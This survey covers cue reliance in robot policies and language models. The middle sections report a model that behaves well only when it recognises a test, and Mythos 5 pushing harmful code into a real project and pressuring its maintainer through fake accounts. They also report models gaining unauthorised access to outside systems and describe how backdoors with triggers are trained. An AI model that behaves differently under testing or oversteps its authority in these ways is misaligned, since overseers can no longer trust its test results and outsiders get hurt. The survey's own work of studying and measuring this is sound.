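A redundant instruction can still influence a policy. π0.5 kept using the instruction on the Object suite, and when the instruction disagreed with the layout, the arm often completed neither task. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, also found large differences between policies. Blank instructions cut average success on LIBERO from 95% to 50% for π0.5 and from 94% to 25% for its predecessor, π0.

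Xie and Alanwar infer that a policy weights an instruction by how much information the instruction adds to the scene. Three suites are a small basis for that rule, and their attempt to test it by changing the training data did not work. They painted a small coloured square in the corner of every training image from the Goal suite, with a different colour for each task. The colour had a cue validity of 1, but the policy did not learn to use it. When the square and the instruction disagreed, the policy followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. Xie and Alanwar suggest that the network could already process instructions before this training began, so it fitted the data using them before it could learn the colour. This resembles gradient starvation, with language as the feature learned first. The training was short and adjusted only part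 of the network, so a longer run might have given a different result. Still, the experiment shows that a tester cannot infer reliance from cue validity alone.

### Told to remain still

A robot is free to guess its task when the instruction is blank, but not when it is told to do nothing. *DERAIL* (2026) tested five policies on four LIBERO suites with every instruction replaced by "remain still". In a separate test, it replaced the camera images with a uniform grey-brown picture and kept the real instructions. Two of the policies, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA, are *world-action models*, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. Each figure for a suite is the percentage of 500 episodes in which the policy completed the original task.

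| Policy | Spatial, "remain still" | Object, "remain still" | Goal, "remain still" | Long, "remain still" | All suites, no vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 58.4 | 96.2 | 9.2 | 77.4 | 0.0 |
| π0 | 26.2 | 30.2 | 1.6 | 19.0 | 1.7 |
| π0.5 | 67.4 | 66.6 | 12.8 | 75.6 | 1.9 |
| Fast-WAM | 40.0 | 86.6 | 4.2 | 53.2 | 0.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 82.6 | 58.0 | 9.8 | 84.2 | 0.1 |

Ordinarily all five succeed in more than 94% of episodes. In this test, though, a "success" means that the arm did a task after someone told it not to move. The low scores on the Goal suite don't show that the arms kept still, because the success rate also falls when an arm picks up the wrong object. Recordings showed arms reaching for objects and grasping them, sometimes while doing a different task from the original one.

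The scores without vision also need checking against what the arms did. Almost all were zero, but π0 and π0.5 got 6.8% and 7.4% on the Goal suite. In those episodes, the arm kept drifting towards the stove while turning in a nearly fixed direction, and sometimes knocked the knob, which completed the task "turn on the stove". That task accounts for 50 of the suite's 500 episodes, so if all 37 of π0.5's successes came from it, the arm completed it by accident 74% of the time.

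The collapse without vision fits what Fei and colleagues found with every camera blacked out. When they blacked out only the camera that views the whole scene, three models still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time using a second camera on the robot's wrist.

The policies might have failed to keep still because they had never learned what the words meant. To test this, *DERAIL* trained OpenVLA-OFT on 100 examples of arms staying motionless after the instruction "remain still", then started it on an ordinary task and switched to that instruction after 5 to 25 steps. Over the next 20 steps, the length of the training examples, the gripper travelled 7.9 cm on average. After 100 steps it had travelled 41 cm and was 23 cm from where it had received the instruction. In all 50 runs it ended at least 10 cm from that point.

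The likely cause is that a gripper close to a bowl is a strong cue, because in ordinary training data a gripper in that position nearly always goes on to grasp the bowl. The same explanation fits a test on the Goal suite that switched between two real tasks. π0.5 completed the new task 90% of the time when the switch came after 10 steps, but 34% when it came after 25 steps. OpenVLA-OFT completed it 12% of the time with a switch after 25 steps. In Xie and Alanwar's test on the same suite, both policies had followed 97% of the swapped instructions when they started from the usual position. Some of the later failures may reflect awkward starting positions rather than the influence of the old task, but the arms did sometimes finish a task other than the one in the new instruction. A tester who changes instructions only at the start will overestimate how well a policy follows them.

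### The instruction is in the network

A policy could ignore an instruction because it fails to read it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four policies on the simulated Object suite, and two of them on real robots, by asking for a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, the arm went to the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of attempts and to the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On real robots, π0.5 went to the original object in 80.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%.

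The team then trained simple classifiers, called *linear probes*, to predict the name of the requested object from the policies' internal signals. The probes were right almost every time in both policies they tested. The name had reached the network but rarely determined the movement. Similarly, one of Bersch and colleagues' image networks contained signs of the right object but lost them in its final step.

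A probe shows that information is present in a network, but not how the network uses it. To explain the failure, Jiang and colleagues examined the networks' *attention*, which controls how much each part of the input contributes to the next calculation. By their measure, words contributed less to the movements than images or readings from the robot's joints did. They acknowledge that this does not establish a cause. The behavioural result alone shows that the policies failed at the task a user would care about.

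The exact figures depend on the copy of the policy and the test. On the Object suite, Jiang and colleagues' copy of π0.5 completed the requested task 11.5% of the time, and Xie and Alanwar's completed it 28% of the time. Both copies usually failed to do what the instruction said, but comparing policies requires the same set-up for each.

Insensitivity to language can also look like an improvement. Zhan and colleagues treat a high success rate with blank instructions as a sign of robustness, and one of their methods raised that rate from 25% to 63% for π0. A higher rate is better when instructions are reworded or lengthened but keep their meaning. When the instruction is blank, a higher rate means that the arm guessed the task from the scene more often, which is desirable only if the user wants an arm that starts work without being asked.

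### Scenes that make the instruction necessary

Another approach is to build scenes from which a policy cannot infer the task. In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave every training example and every test its own arrangement of objects, including several that the arm could pick up and several places to put them. To check that this made the instruction necessary, they replaced each instruction with a random one from the benchmark. The success rate of π0.5, the strongest policy they tested on single-arm tasks, fell sharply, and its few successes came when it attempted the right task by chance. On LIBERO's Object suite, by contrast, the same policy had completed most tasks with an unreadable instruction.

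Wilcox and colleagues also score whether a policy did the wrong task. If S is the rate at which it completes the requested task and D the rate at which it completes another task in the scene, the *language-following rate* is

L = S / (S + D)

On familiar single-arm tasks, π0.5 had an S of 62.8% and an L of 87.6%, which implies a D of about 9%. Per 100 episodes, it did the right task about 63 times, the wrong one 9 times and neither 28 times, so most of its failures were failures to finish anything. When the objects belonged to categories absent from its training, S was 26.4% and L was 44.1%. That implies a D of about 33%, so it completed the wrong task more often than the right one.

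The success rates alone would show that unfamiliar objects are harder, but not that the arm could still pick up and place an object when it chose the wrong object and the wrong location. L leaves out episodes in which the arm reached for the wrong object and dropped it, as Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge, so it can make a clumsy policy look better at following language than it is. It also gives little information about a policy that seldom finishes any task.

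Robot training itself may weaken the ability to follow unfamiliar instructions. On two-armed tasks with new categories of object, π0.5 had an L of 28.7% and succeeded 18.6% of the time. GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose language model that controlled the arms through written commands and had no training on the benchmark, had an L of 79.5% and succeeded 52.4% of the time. But it did worse than π0.5 on familiar tasks, and took about 13 times as long to decide on its movements as the simulated robot took to make them.

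### What a benchmark needs before a removal test means anything

A designer should first work out how well a policy could score without reading the instruction. Call that score b, and the policy's ordinary score s. Removing the instruction cannot be expected to lower the score by much more than s − b points. On the Object suite, the layout identifies the task, so b is close to 100% and little drop can be expected. On the Goal suite, b is 10%, so a policy that ordinarily scores 98% can lose 88 points. If b is not obvious from the design, the designer can estimate it by training a policy on the same examples with the instructions left blank, as in a question-only baseline.

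Lowering b requires scenes with several tasks that the robot has learned to do. Otherwise, a failure to follow a new instruction will look the same as a failure to grasp an unfamiliar object. Jiang and colleagues met this condition in simulation by asking only for objects that also appeared in the training data. Scenes should also vary, as they do in MESA, because a policy that sees one fixed scene can learn a default task for it. Some tests should change the instruction after the arm has started to move, when the half-finished task is a cue that conflicts with the new instruction.

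The scoring must record which task the arm completed and whether it moved at all. This matters most when the instruction is missing and the scene allows several tasks. A sensible robot would wait or ask, but an ordinary success rate counts waiting as a failure and a lucky guess as a success. *DERAIL* avoided this in its stop test by measuring how far the gripper travelled, so the arm could score perfectly only by staying still.

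## Language models whose good behaviour depends on a cue

Safety testers put a language model in situations where it could do something harmful and count how often it does. They want to predict its behaviour with real users, but a test often differs from real use in ways the model can detect, such as exam-style questions or an oddly tidy scenario. If the model behaves well only when it detects such a difference, that difference is a cue. The core evidence is whatever makes the action wrong, such as harm to another person. A good test score then doesn't show that the model will behave well without the cue, just as the CoinRun agent's score, while the coin was always beside the end wall, didn't show that it would go to the coin elsewhere.

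*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and otherwise misbehaves in a share m of cases. If it recognises a share r of its tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of m(1 − r). If m is 20%, they will measure 10% for a model that recognises half of its tests and 1% for one that recognises 95%, although both would misbehave equally often with real users. A new version that scores better may be safer, or it may only be better at recognising tests.

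### Recognising a test

Needham and colleagues introduced the term "evaluation awareness" in 2025. They showed frontier models transcripts of evaluations and of ordinary use and asked them to tell the two apart. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models did well above chance. Researchers have since found the same ability in models with downloadable weights, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that it increases with model size.

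Asking a model directly whether it was being tested shows that it can recognise a test, but not that it did so while working, because the question itself raises the possibility. So testers also search the model's written reasoning for spontaneous mentions of a test, usually with another language model as judge. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used both methods on two versions of Claude, Anthropic's model. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so someone who tracked only those would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

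Donnelly and colleagues tried to build a model whose answer to each prompt shows whether it recognises an evaluation. They fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of models called X100, which add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training suppressed mentions of tests in the model's reasoning. The table shows how often the sign appeared, in per cent, under two system prompts (standing instructions given before a conversation). One told the model that it was an X100, and the other also told it that the conversation was an evaluation.

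| Prompts | Told it is an X100 | Also told it is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 |
| Agentic misalignment (chances to misbehave during a task) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 14.8 | 62.1 |

The model recognised exam questions almost every time but rarely recognised the safety tests, which are the ones that matter here. Before the fine-tuning, its reasoning had mentioned a possible evaluation on 14% of the HarmBench prompts, so the training may have narrowed what it treats as a test. The third row also gives reason for caution about the sign, because either the model disbelieved a plain statement that it was under evaluation, or the sign does not track recognition in that kind of task.

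Before the sign appeared, the team tried to predict it from the model's internal signals. They used ten linear probes, 22 readouts that translate the signals into words, and a second model trained to answer questions about them. None did consistently better than chance. All of these detectors came from the original Qwen model, so changes made by the fine-tuning may explain part of the failure. Probes can also appear to succeed when they have learned something else. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning that prompt format can confound them. For example, a probe that has learned to spot multiple-choice questions would seem to detect evaluation awareness in any dataset where the test prompts are exams.

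### Removing the sign of a test

Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes how the model behaves. Testers have tried to find out whether it does by making tests more realistic, editing the model's reasoning and changing its internal signals.

Making tests more realistic is the least intrusive of these methods. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a sabotage test whose transcripts the models could not reliably tell from real use. They found no confirmed sabotage. This is better evidence than the same result from an obvious test, though the models may still have recognised some of the test transcripts. In other UK AISI tests, two newer Claude models made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research, but UK AISI could not rule out that awareness of the test had changed their behaviour. At least one outside evaluator declined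 to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

A more direct method is to edit the model's reasoning. The tester inserts or deletes a remark such as "this is probably a test" and lets the model continue. Donnelly and colleagues cite two studies with conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that such edits changed how often models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that such edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Both may be right, since they measured different behaviour, but the second result supports an objection to much of this research. A model may mention the test and then do what it would have done anyway. Other researchers have found that models that mention tests more often also tend to behave more safely. This correlation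 doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who trains hard for safety may also produce models that write about tests more often.

The most intrusive method is *steering*, which changes the model's internal signals while it works. The tester records the signals at some layer for prompts such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and for prompts such as "You are talking to a real user". The difference between the averages gives a direction:

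v = average signal (evaluator) − average signal (real user)

Subtracting a multiple of v from the signal should then make the model respond more as it would to a real user. Hua and colleagues tested this on a model they had trained to write type hints, which are optional notes in a program about its data, only under evaluation. Steering the model towards real use reduced the type hints. Because the researchers had planted the behaviour, they knew what the model would do if it were unaware of being evaluated. Researchers can't check their results this way when the behaviour arises naturally. When Abdelnabi and Salem steered several models in 2025, the effects on safety-relevant behaviour differed in size and even in direction.

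Steering can also damage other abilities. An altered signal may be unlike anything the network met in training, as with the black squares that led a network to mistake a flatworm for a crossword puzzle, and a change in behaviour may then have nothing to do with tests. Donnelly and colleagues limited this risk by trying several strengths on two sets of prompts. They chose pushes of 10% to 12% of the signal's size at each of six layers, which had the most effect without lowering performance. Abilities that those prompts did not exercise could still have suffered. A push of the same size in a random direction would be a useful control, like the irrelevant region that Lotfinia and colleagues hid in each X-ray.

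### Telling the model that the target is real

Signs that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that no real person can be hurt. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without the model's usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case it tried to get harmful code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had no part in the exercise. It caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas".

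The model may have attacked because it took the maintainer for part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by changing the model's information. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's history with a written summary. The team stopped the original run just before the attack, made such a summary, and added up to 16 edits which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator that had no internet access answering its commands. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would be within the exercise's scope and whether it would harm a real person.

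After about four edits, on average, the model more often answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope than that it was acceptable. But its conduct did not change, and with all 16 edits in place it continued the attack in every run. If the model had attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated, removing the grounds for that belief should have reduced the attacks. The team's other evidence also suggests that the belief was not the cause. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about the maintainer, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect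 that training to complete tasks causes it, but they had no access to the training and describe their evidence for the cause as indirect.

When the summary also contained a section telling the model not to attack, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs (12%). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 31%. The model's restraint therefore depended much more on a written prohibition than on evidence that a real person would be hurt. This is worrying because nobody can list every prohibition in advance.

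The replay has weaknesses. It began with the attack already under way and a summary that described the plan, which may have kept the models attacking, much as a half-finished task kept a robot arm moving after an instruction to stop. The scope of an exercise also normally appears in the user's instructions, not in a summary. The gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question. When the team asked about harm, six of the seven models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they had said that attacking would hurt real people. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models, all of them Claude.

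In Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

To test whether the behaviour was limited to one incident, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated exercises in which the intended route had already failed. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason found in its reasoning.

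| Model | Attempted delivery (%) | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

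GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 got the same score for different reasons. A model that stops because it can't open an email account may go further when it can easily get one.

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 behaved far better, but they also suspected far more often that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned this suspicion in only 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore don't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Their caution is reasonable, but the drop in misbehaviour is so large that awareness can explain only so much of it. By the formula m(1 − r), a model with Mythos 5's underlying rate of 60% would have to recognise 99.5% of the tests to score 0.3%. If Mythos 5.1 recognised 90% of them, its rate in the rest would be 3%, a twentieth of Mythos 5's. Awareness could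 explain the whole improvement only if the model recognised almost every test, which can't be ruled out from the transcripts because models don't always mention recognising one.

GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite problem. In 89% of runs, it stated in its reasoning that the responses to its commands were fabricated, yet it still attempted delivery in 32%. It may have gone ahead because it thought no real people were involved, in which case the test overestimates the risk. Either way, its actions were outside its instructions. A model can reasonably behave differently in a simulation, since a hacking exercise calls for actions that would be crimes elsewhere, but it has to be right that the situation is simulated.

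Models have already mistaken a real setting for a simulated one outside planned experiments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the instructions told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, while a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The instructions conflicted with what the models could observe, and Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread the evidence that the internet was real. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious, so such conflicts were rare, at least in Anthropic's own records.

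### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Training can also attach bad behaviour to a cue on purpose, so that the behaviour stays away when the cue is absent. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, developed a method that works in four steps:

1. Take training examples that teach something useful along with an unwanted trait.
2. Add a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, and leave the answers as they are.
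3. Fine-tune the model on these examples in the usual way.
4. Use and test the model without the added prompt.

They first tried it on two harmless traits, rewriting the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters and fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on them. When the training examples had no added prompt, the model learned both habits and carried them over to unrelated conversations. When every example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English and still often used capitals. Asking for capitals during training had the reverse effect. In another test, half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the Spanish instruction was added to the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

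The likely mechanism follows from the training loss. Suppose that, before fine-tuning, the model would answer an English question in Spanish with a probability of 0.001. A Spanish answer in the training data then has a loss of −log₂ 0.001, or about 10 bits, and training reduces that loss by making the model more likely to answer in Spanish. With an instruction to speak Spanish in the prompt, the probability might already be 0.9 and the loss 0.15 bits, so training has little left to change. Gradient starvation works in much the same way, except that here the trainer chooses which feature lowers the loss.

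Tan and colleagues tested this account by first teaching a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, although it mentions no language. "You are Alice" worked much less well. It should have left the model speaking Spanish without capitals, but the average probability of such replies was below 1%. So a prompt seems to work through what the model already associates with it, though not reliably.

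The method can reduce *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault makes it behave badly in general. For example, models fine-tuned to write insecure code have expressed hostility to people. The team used three narrow datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd tastes in art and music. Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated the general misbehaviour in all three cases. The models kept the habits they were trained on, so the one trained on insecure code still wrote it.

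The prompt's wording matters a good deal. A prompt that mentioned writing code but not the flaw had no protective effect. A prompt also has to elicit the trait before training, and *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts often failed to do so, possibly because the untrained model refused harmful requests. The paper cites evidence that prompts that elicit the trait more strongly before training protect better, so developers can test prompts before they train the model.

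However, when Tan and colleagues tested the inoculated insecure-code models under other system prompts, the general misbehaviour came back fairly easily. A short statement about the kind of code the model writes was enough, even though it had not appeared in training and did not ask for malice. (The paper gives the statement as "You write insecure code" in one place and "You write secure code" in another.) Tan and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to show this behaviour only in certain contexts. If so, a tester who uses only the default prompt will see a well-behaved model, even though it may misbehave for a customer whose system prompt resembles the inoculation.

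### Faults that need a trigger

A *backdoor* is a fault that someone trains into a model so that it appears only when a particular trigger is present. Tan and colleagues made one by training a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code whose requests contained an unusual string of characters, and 6,000 examples of secure code whose requests did not. The model then gave misaligned answers when the string was present and aligned answers otherwise.

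In tests without the trigger string, this model behaves like a sound one, and more tests of the same kind don't help. If a model passes 3,000 randomly chosen prompts without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 prompts of the same kind. That conclusion doesn't extend to prompts with the trigger if none of the 3,000 contained it. If a trigger turns up by accident in one prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it, while a service that answers 100 million prompts a day will receive it about 100 times daily. An attacker who knows the trigger can use it whenever they like. A tester has almost no chance of guessing it, since even a string of eight lowercase letters has about 209 billion possibilities.

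When safety training leaves out the trigger, the loss does not constrain the model's answers to prompts that contain it, just as it does not constrain the answer when an X-ray is missing. Donnelly and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which researchers trained deceptive behaviour into models and the behaviour persisted through safety training.

Inoculation can help here even when the trainer doesn't know the trigger. Tan and colleagues added a prompt describing an assistant that is malicious only when the user's message contains "an unusual token", which made the backdoor much less effective. Prompts that mentioned malice but no trigger worked much less well, probably because they did not fit the 6,000 examples of good behaviour. The trainer doesn't need to know which examples are poisoned, but needs to suspect that some are and guess roughly what kind of trigger they contain.

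A model may also be able to report its own backdoor. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that backdoored models agreed with the statement that their behaviour depends in an unusual way on a feature of the user's message. Asking takes little effort and needs no knowledge of the trigger, so it is worth including in a safety test. A denial is weak evidence, though, because Mythos 5's answers about the maintainer differed greatly from what it went on to do.

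## Training systems to notice a missing cue

A developer can retrain a system that fails a cue test. The system should learn to keep answering when the remaining input is enough to determine the answer, and to decline when it isn't. For example, a patient's history and blood tests may be enough for a diagnosis without the X-ray.

These aims conflict because training a model to answer without its images helps when the images are redundant, but it also makes the model answer more often when they are needed.

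### Leaving inputs out during training

*Modality dropout* prepares a system for missing inputs by hiding some of them at random during training. Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015), in *ModDrop*, used an early form in a gesture-recognition system that came first of 17 teams in a 2014 competition. The procedure is short:

1. For each training example, pick at random which inputs to hide, leaving at least one.
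2. Put a fixed placeholder value where each hidden input would be.
3. Train on the usual label.
4. In use, put the same placeholder wherever an input is missing.

*Knockout* (2024) explains why it works to replace some inputs with placeholders during training. A network trained on complete data learns only the probability of each answer given all the inputs. With placeholders, the same network also learns the probabilities given each smaller set of inputs. The choice of what to hide must not depend on the example, or the missing input itself becomes a cue. If training hid X-rays mostly for healthy patients, the network would learn to treat a missing X-ray as a sign of health. *ShapKO* (2026) avoids this by choosing what to hide independently of both the inputs and the label.

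Without such training, an extra input can make a model worse at using the others. In *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models on text and images together, then tested them on text alone. These models did worse than models trained only on text in 26 of 27 settings. Training on every example both with and without its image recovered 2 to 14 points of F1 (an accuracy score out of 100 that accounts for unequal class sizes) on one dataset. It lowered the score by 0.5 to 1.4 points when the image was present.

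That dataset also shows how the two aims conflict. The task is to judge whether a photograph supports a sentence, so without the photograph a model can only guess from the sentence, as the hypothesis-only baselines did. Sui and colleagues count the gain as robustness, but someone who wanted to know what the photograph showed would still be getting guesses, though better-informed ones.

The developer must also choose how often to hide inputs. *AffectVerse* (2026), a paper on a system that recognises emotions from several kinds of input, compared three rates. The table's last column is calculated from the two before it.

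| Dropout rate | Loss with all inputs (points) | Further loss when inputs are missing (points) | Total loss when inputs are missing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.6 |

Doubling the dropout rate narrowed the gap between scores on complete and incomplete inputs, but only by lowering the score on complete ones. By these figures, a rate of 0.15 is better than no dropout if inputs are missing in more than about 18% of cases.

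*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) notes that gains from dropout vary a good deal between designs and datasets. In *MuteBench*, Zheng, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested six systems on nine clinical datasets. On wearable-sensor data with half the channels missing, AUC fell by 0.092 for a system with built-in dropout of up to 40%, but by only 0.038 for a simpler design that processes each channel separately.

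More elaborate methods may not be worth the trouble. Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025, *Fusion or Confusion?*) rebuilt 19 published methods for combining inputs and compared them with a plain network that skips missing inputs, using nine datasets. After equal tuning, no method had more than about a 30% probability of beating the plain network by over one percentage point.

### Giving the rare cases more weight

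Unlike dropout, *group reweighting* addresses cues that are present but misleading, such as a land background behind a waterbird. It changes how much each training example counts. For Waterbirds, the developer weights each image in inverse proportion to the size of its bird-and-background group, so one of the 56 waterbirds on land counts as much as 62 of the 3,498 landbirds on land. In the weighted data, the background matches the bird half the time, so it doesn't help predict the bird.

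The developer can instead discard images until the groups are equal in size, though that leaves only 224 of the 4,795. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites work in which discarding images helped very large networks but weighting failed. Weighting probably failed because a network large enough to fit every training image has almost no loss left for the weights to multiply.

Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method, adjusts each group's weight during training, ideally until the groups have equal losses. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that a group with many wrong labels will keep a high loss, and the network may memorise the errors. *SAGE* reports a worst-group accuracy of 89.9% for group DRO on Waterbirds, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training. Real data can be harder, and on a collection of chest X-rays, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*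 (2026) lists 74.5% for the worst group.

These methods require someone to have named the cue and labelled it in every training image. Researchers have tried to infer the groups instead. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) picked out likely minority images by how strongly a trained network reacted to altered versions of them. In a single run on one dataset, Waterbirds, retraining with more weight on those images raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, although the method flagged about twice as many images as it should have. Delzer and Bender used an automatic tool to label groups, but the labels were too poor to use on some of their datasets.

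Reweighting can also do harm when the link it removes is real. Suppose a disease affects 10% of all patients but 20% of a small group. Reweighting to make group membership uninformative multiplies the odds for the group's members by (1/9)/(1/4), or 4/9, so a patient whose true risk is 50% gets an estimate of 31%. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found that the smaller group's estimates shift more, because the overall rate is closer to the larger group's rate. In its tests, reweighting lowered the log-odds for the group with more disease by 0.26 when that group was the minority and by 0.07 when it was the majority. These lower estimates lead to more missed cases among the people most at risk.

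### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that networks that rely on the background to classify birds have often learned to recognise the birds as well. Their ordinary network correctly classified 73.8% of the images in its worst Waterbirds group, and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with grey. A network trained without any counterexamples to the usual pairing of bird and background scored 38.4% on the original images and 94% on the grey ones.

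The fault therefore lay largely in how the last layer weighted the features, which suggested retraining only that layer. The method trains the network as usual, freezes everything except the last layer, and fits a new last layer on a small set of held-out images in which all the groups are equally common. According to *SAGE*, this gives 92.9% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 93.3% on average, slightly better than group DRO, and it needs group labels only for the held-out images. Even for large ImageNet networks, the retraining takes minutes on one graphics processor.

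The repair depends on whether the earlier layers kept the core evidence. These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which helps. Kirichenko and colleagues could not recover the harder feature, the vehicle, nearly as well from stacked images of a digit above a car or truck when the digit always gave the answer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard useful information before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy by fitting the new classifier to features from every layer.

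In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the balance of the training and held-out sets and found that retraining the last layer helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Earlier work had found gains even when the two were equally unbalanced, which suggested that the labels might be unnecessary. Some earlier successes had balanced the held-out set indirectly, for example by giving more weight to images the first network got wrong. Reducing reliance on one cue can also strengthen reliance on another, as it did with UrbanCars, and later fine-tuning on biased data may undo the improvement.

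### Teaching a model to decline

None of these methods teaches a system to refuse to answer, and ordinary training never covers a missing or unrelated image. Ahmed and colleagues add those cases to the training data. They show each question four times: with its own image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong image of another kind (such as a shop sign). They train the model to answer correctly in the first case and refuse in the other three. They used 3,000 questions from ten subject areas, which gave 12,000 examples, and adjusted only a small set of added parameters in the language part of the model. An earlier stage trains the connection between the image and language parts to match each question to its own image rather than to four wrong ones.

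The same recipe was applied to ten models, some with several random seeds, for a total of 15 runs. On 1,000 new questions, the mirage rate over the three kinds of unusable image fell in every run, from 45.0–88.2%, depending on the model, to 2.9–18.1%. An AI judge scored the replies, and a check against 420 human labels suggests that it overcounts mirages.

The training also made the models refuse some valid images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which the team trained four times, refused between 3.5% and 25.0% of them depending on the seed, and the runs with the fewest mirages refused the most. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, refused 44.3% of valid images, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

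How much wrong refusals matter in practice depends on how rare bad images are. Three quarters of the test inputs were unusable, but in a hospital the share might be 1%. At its average rates (9.4% mirages, 14.8% refusals of valid images), Qwen would then refuse about 91 of the 100 bad images in 10,000 requests, along with 1,465 of the 9,900 good ones. Only one refusal in 17 would be of a bad image. Developers can shift the balance after training by making a refusal's first word less likely. In one run, this cut refusals of valid images from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised the mirage rate from 6.0% to 10.3%.

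The team retrained the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different mixtures of training examples to find out which examples mattered. The figures are percentages on 500 development questions.

| Training examples | Mirages: black image | Mirages: wrong, same kind | Mirages: wrong, other kind | Valid images refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Right and black images | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
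| Right images and wrong ones of the same kind | 62.4 | 25.4 | 5.0 | 10.8 |
| All four | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |
| Right images, with some unanswerable questions | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 |

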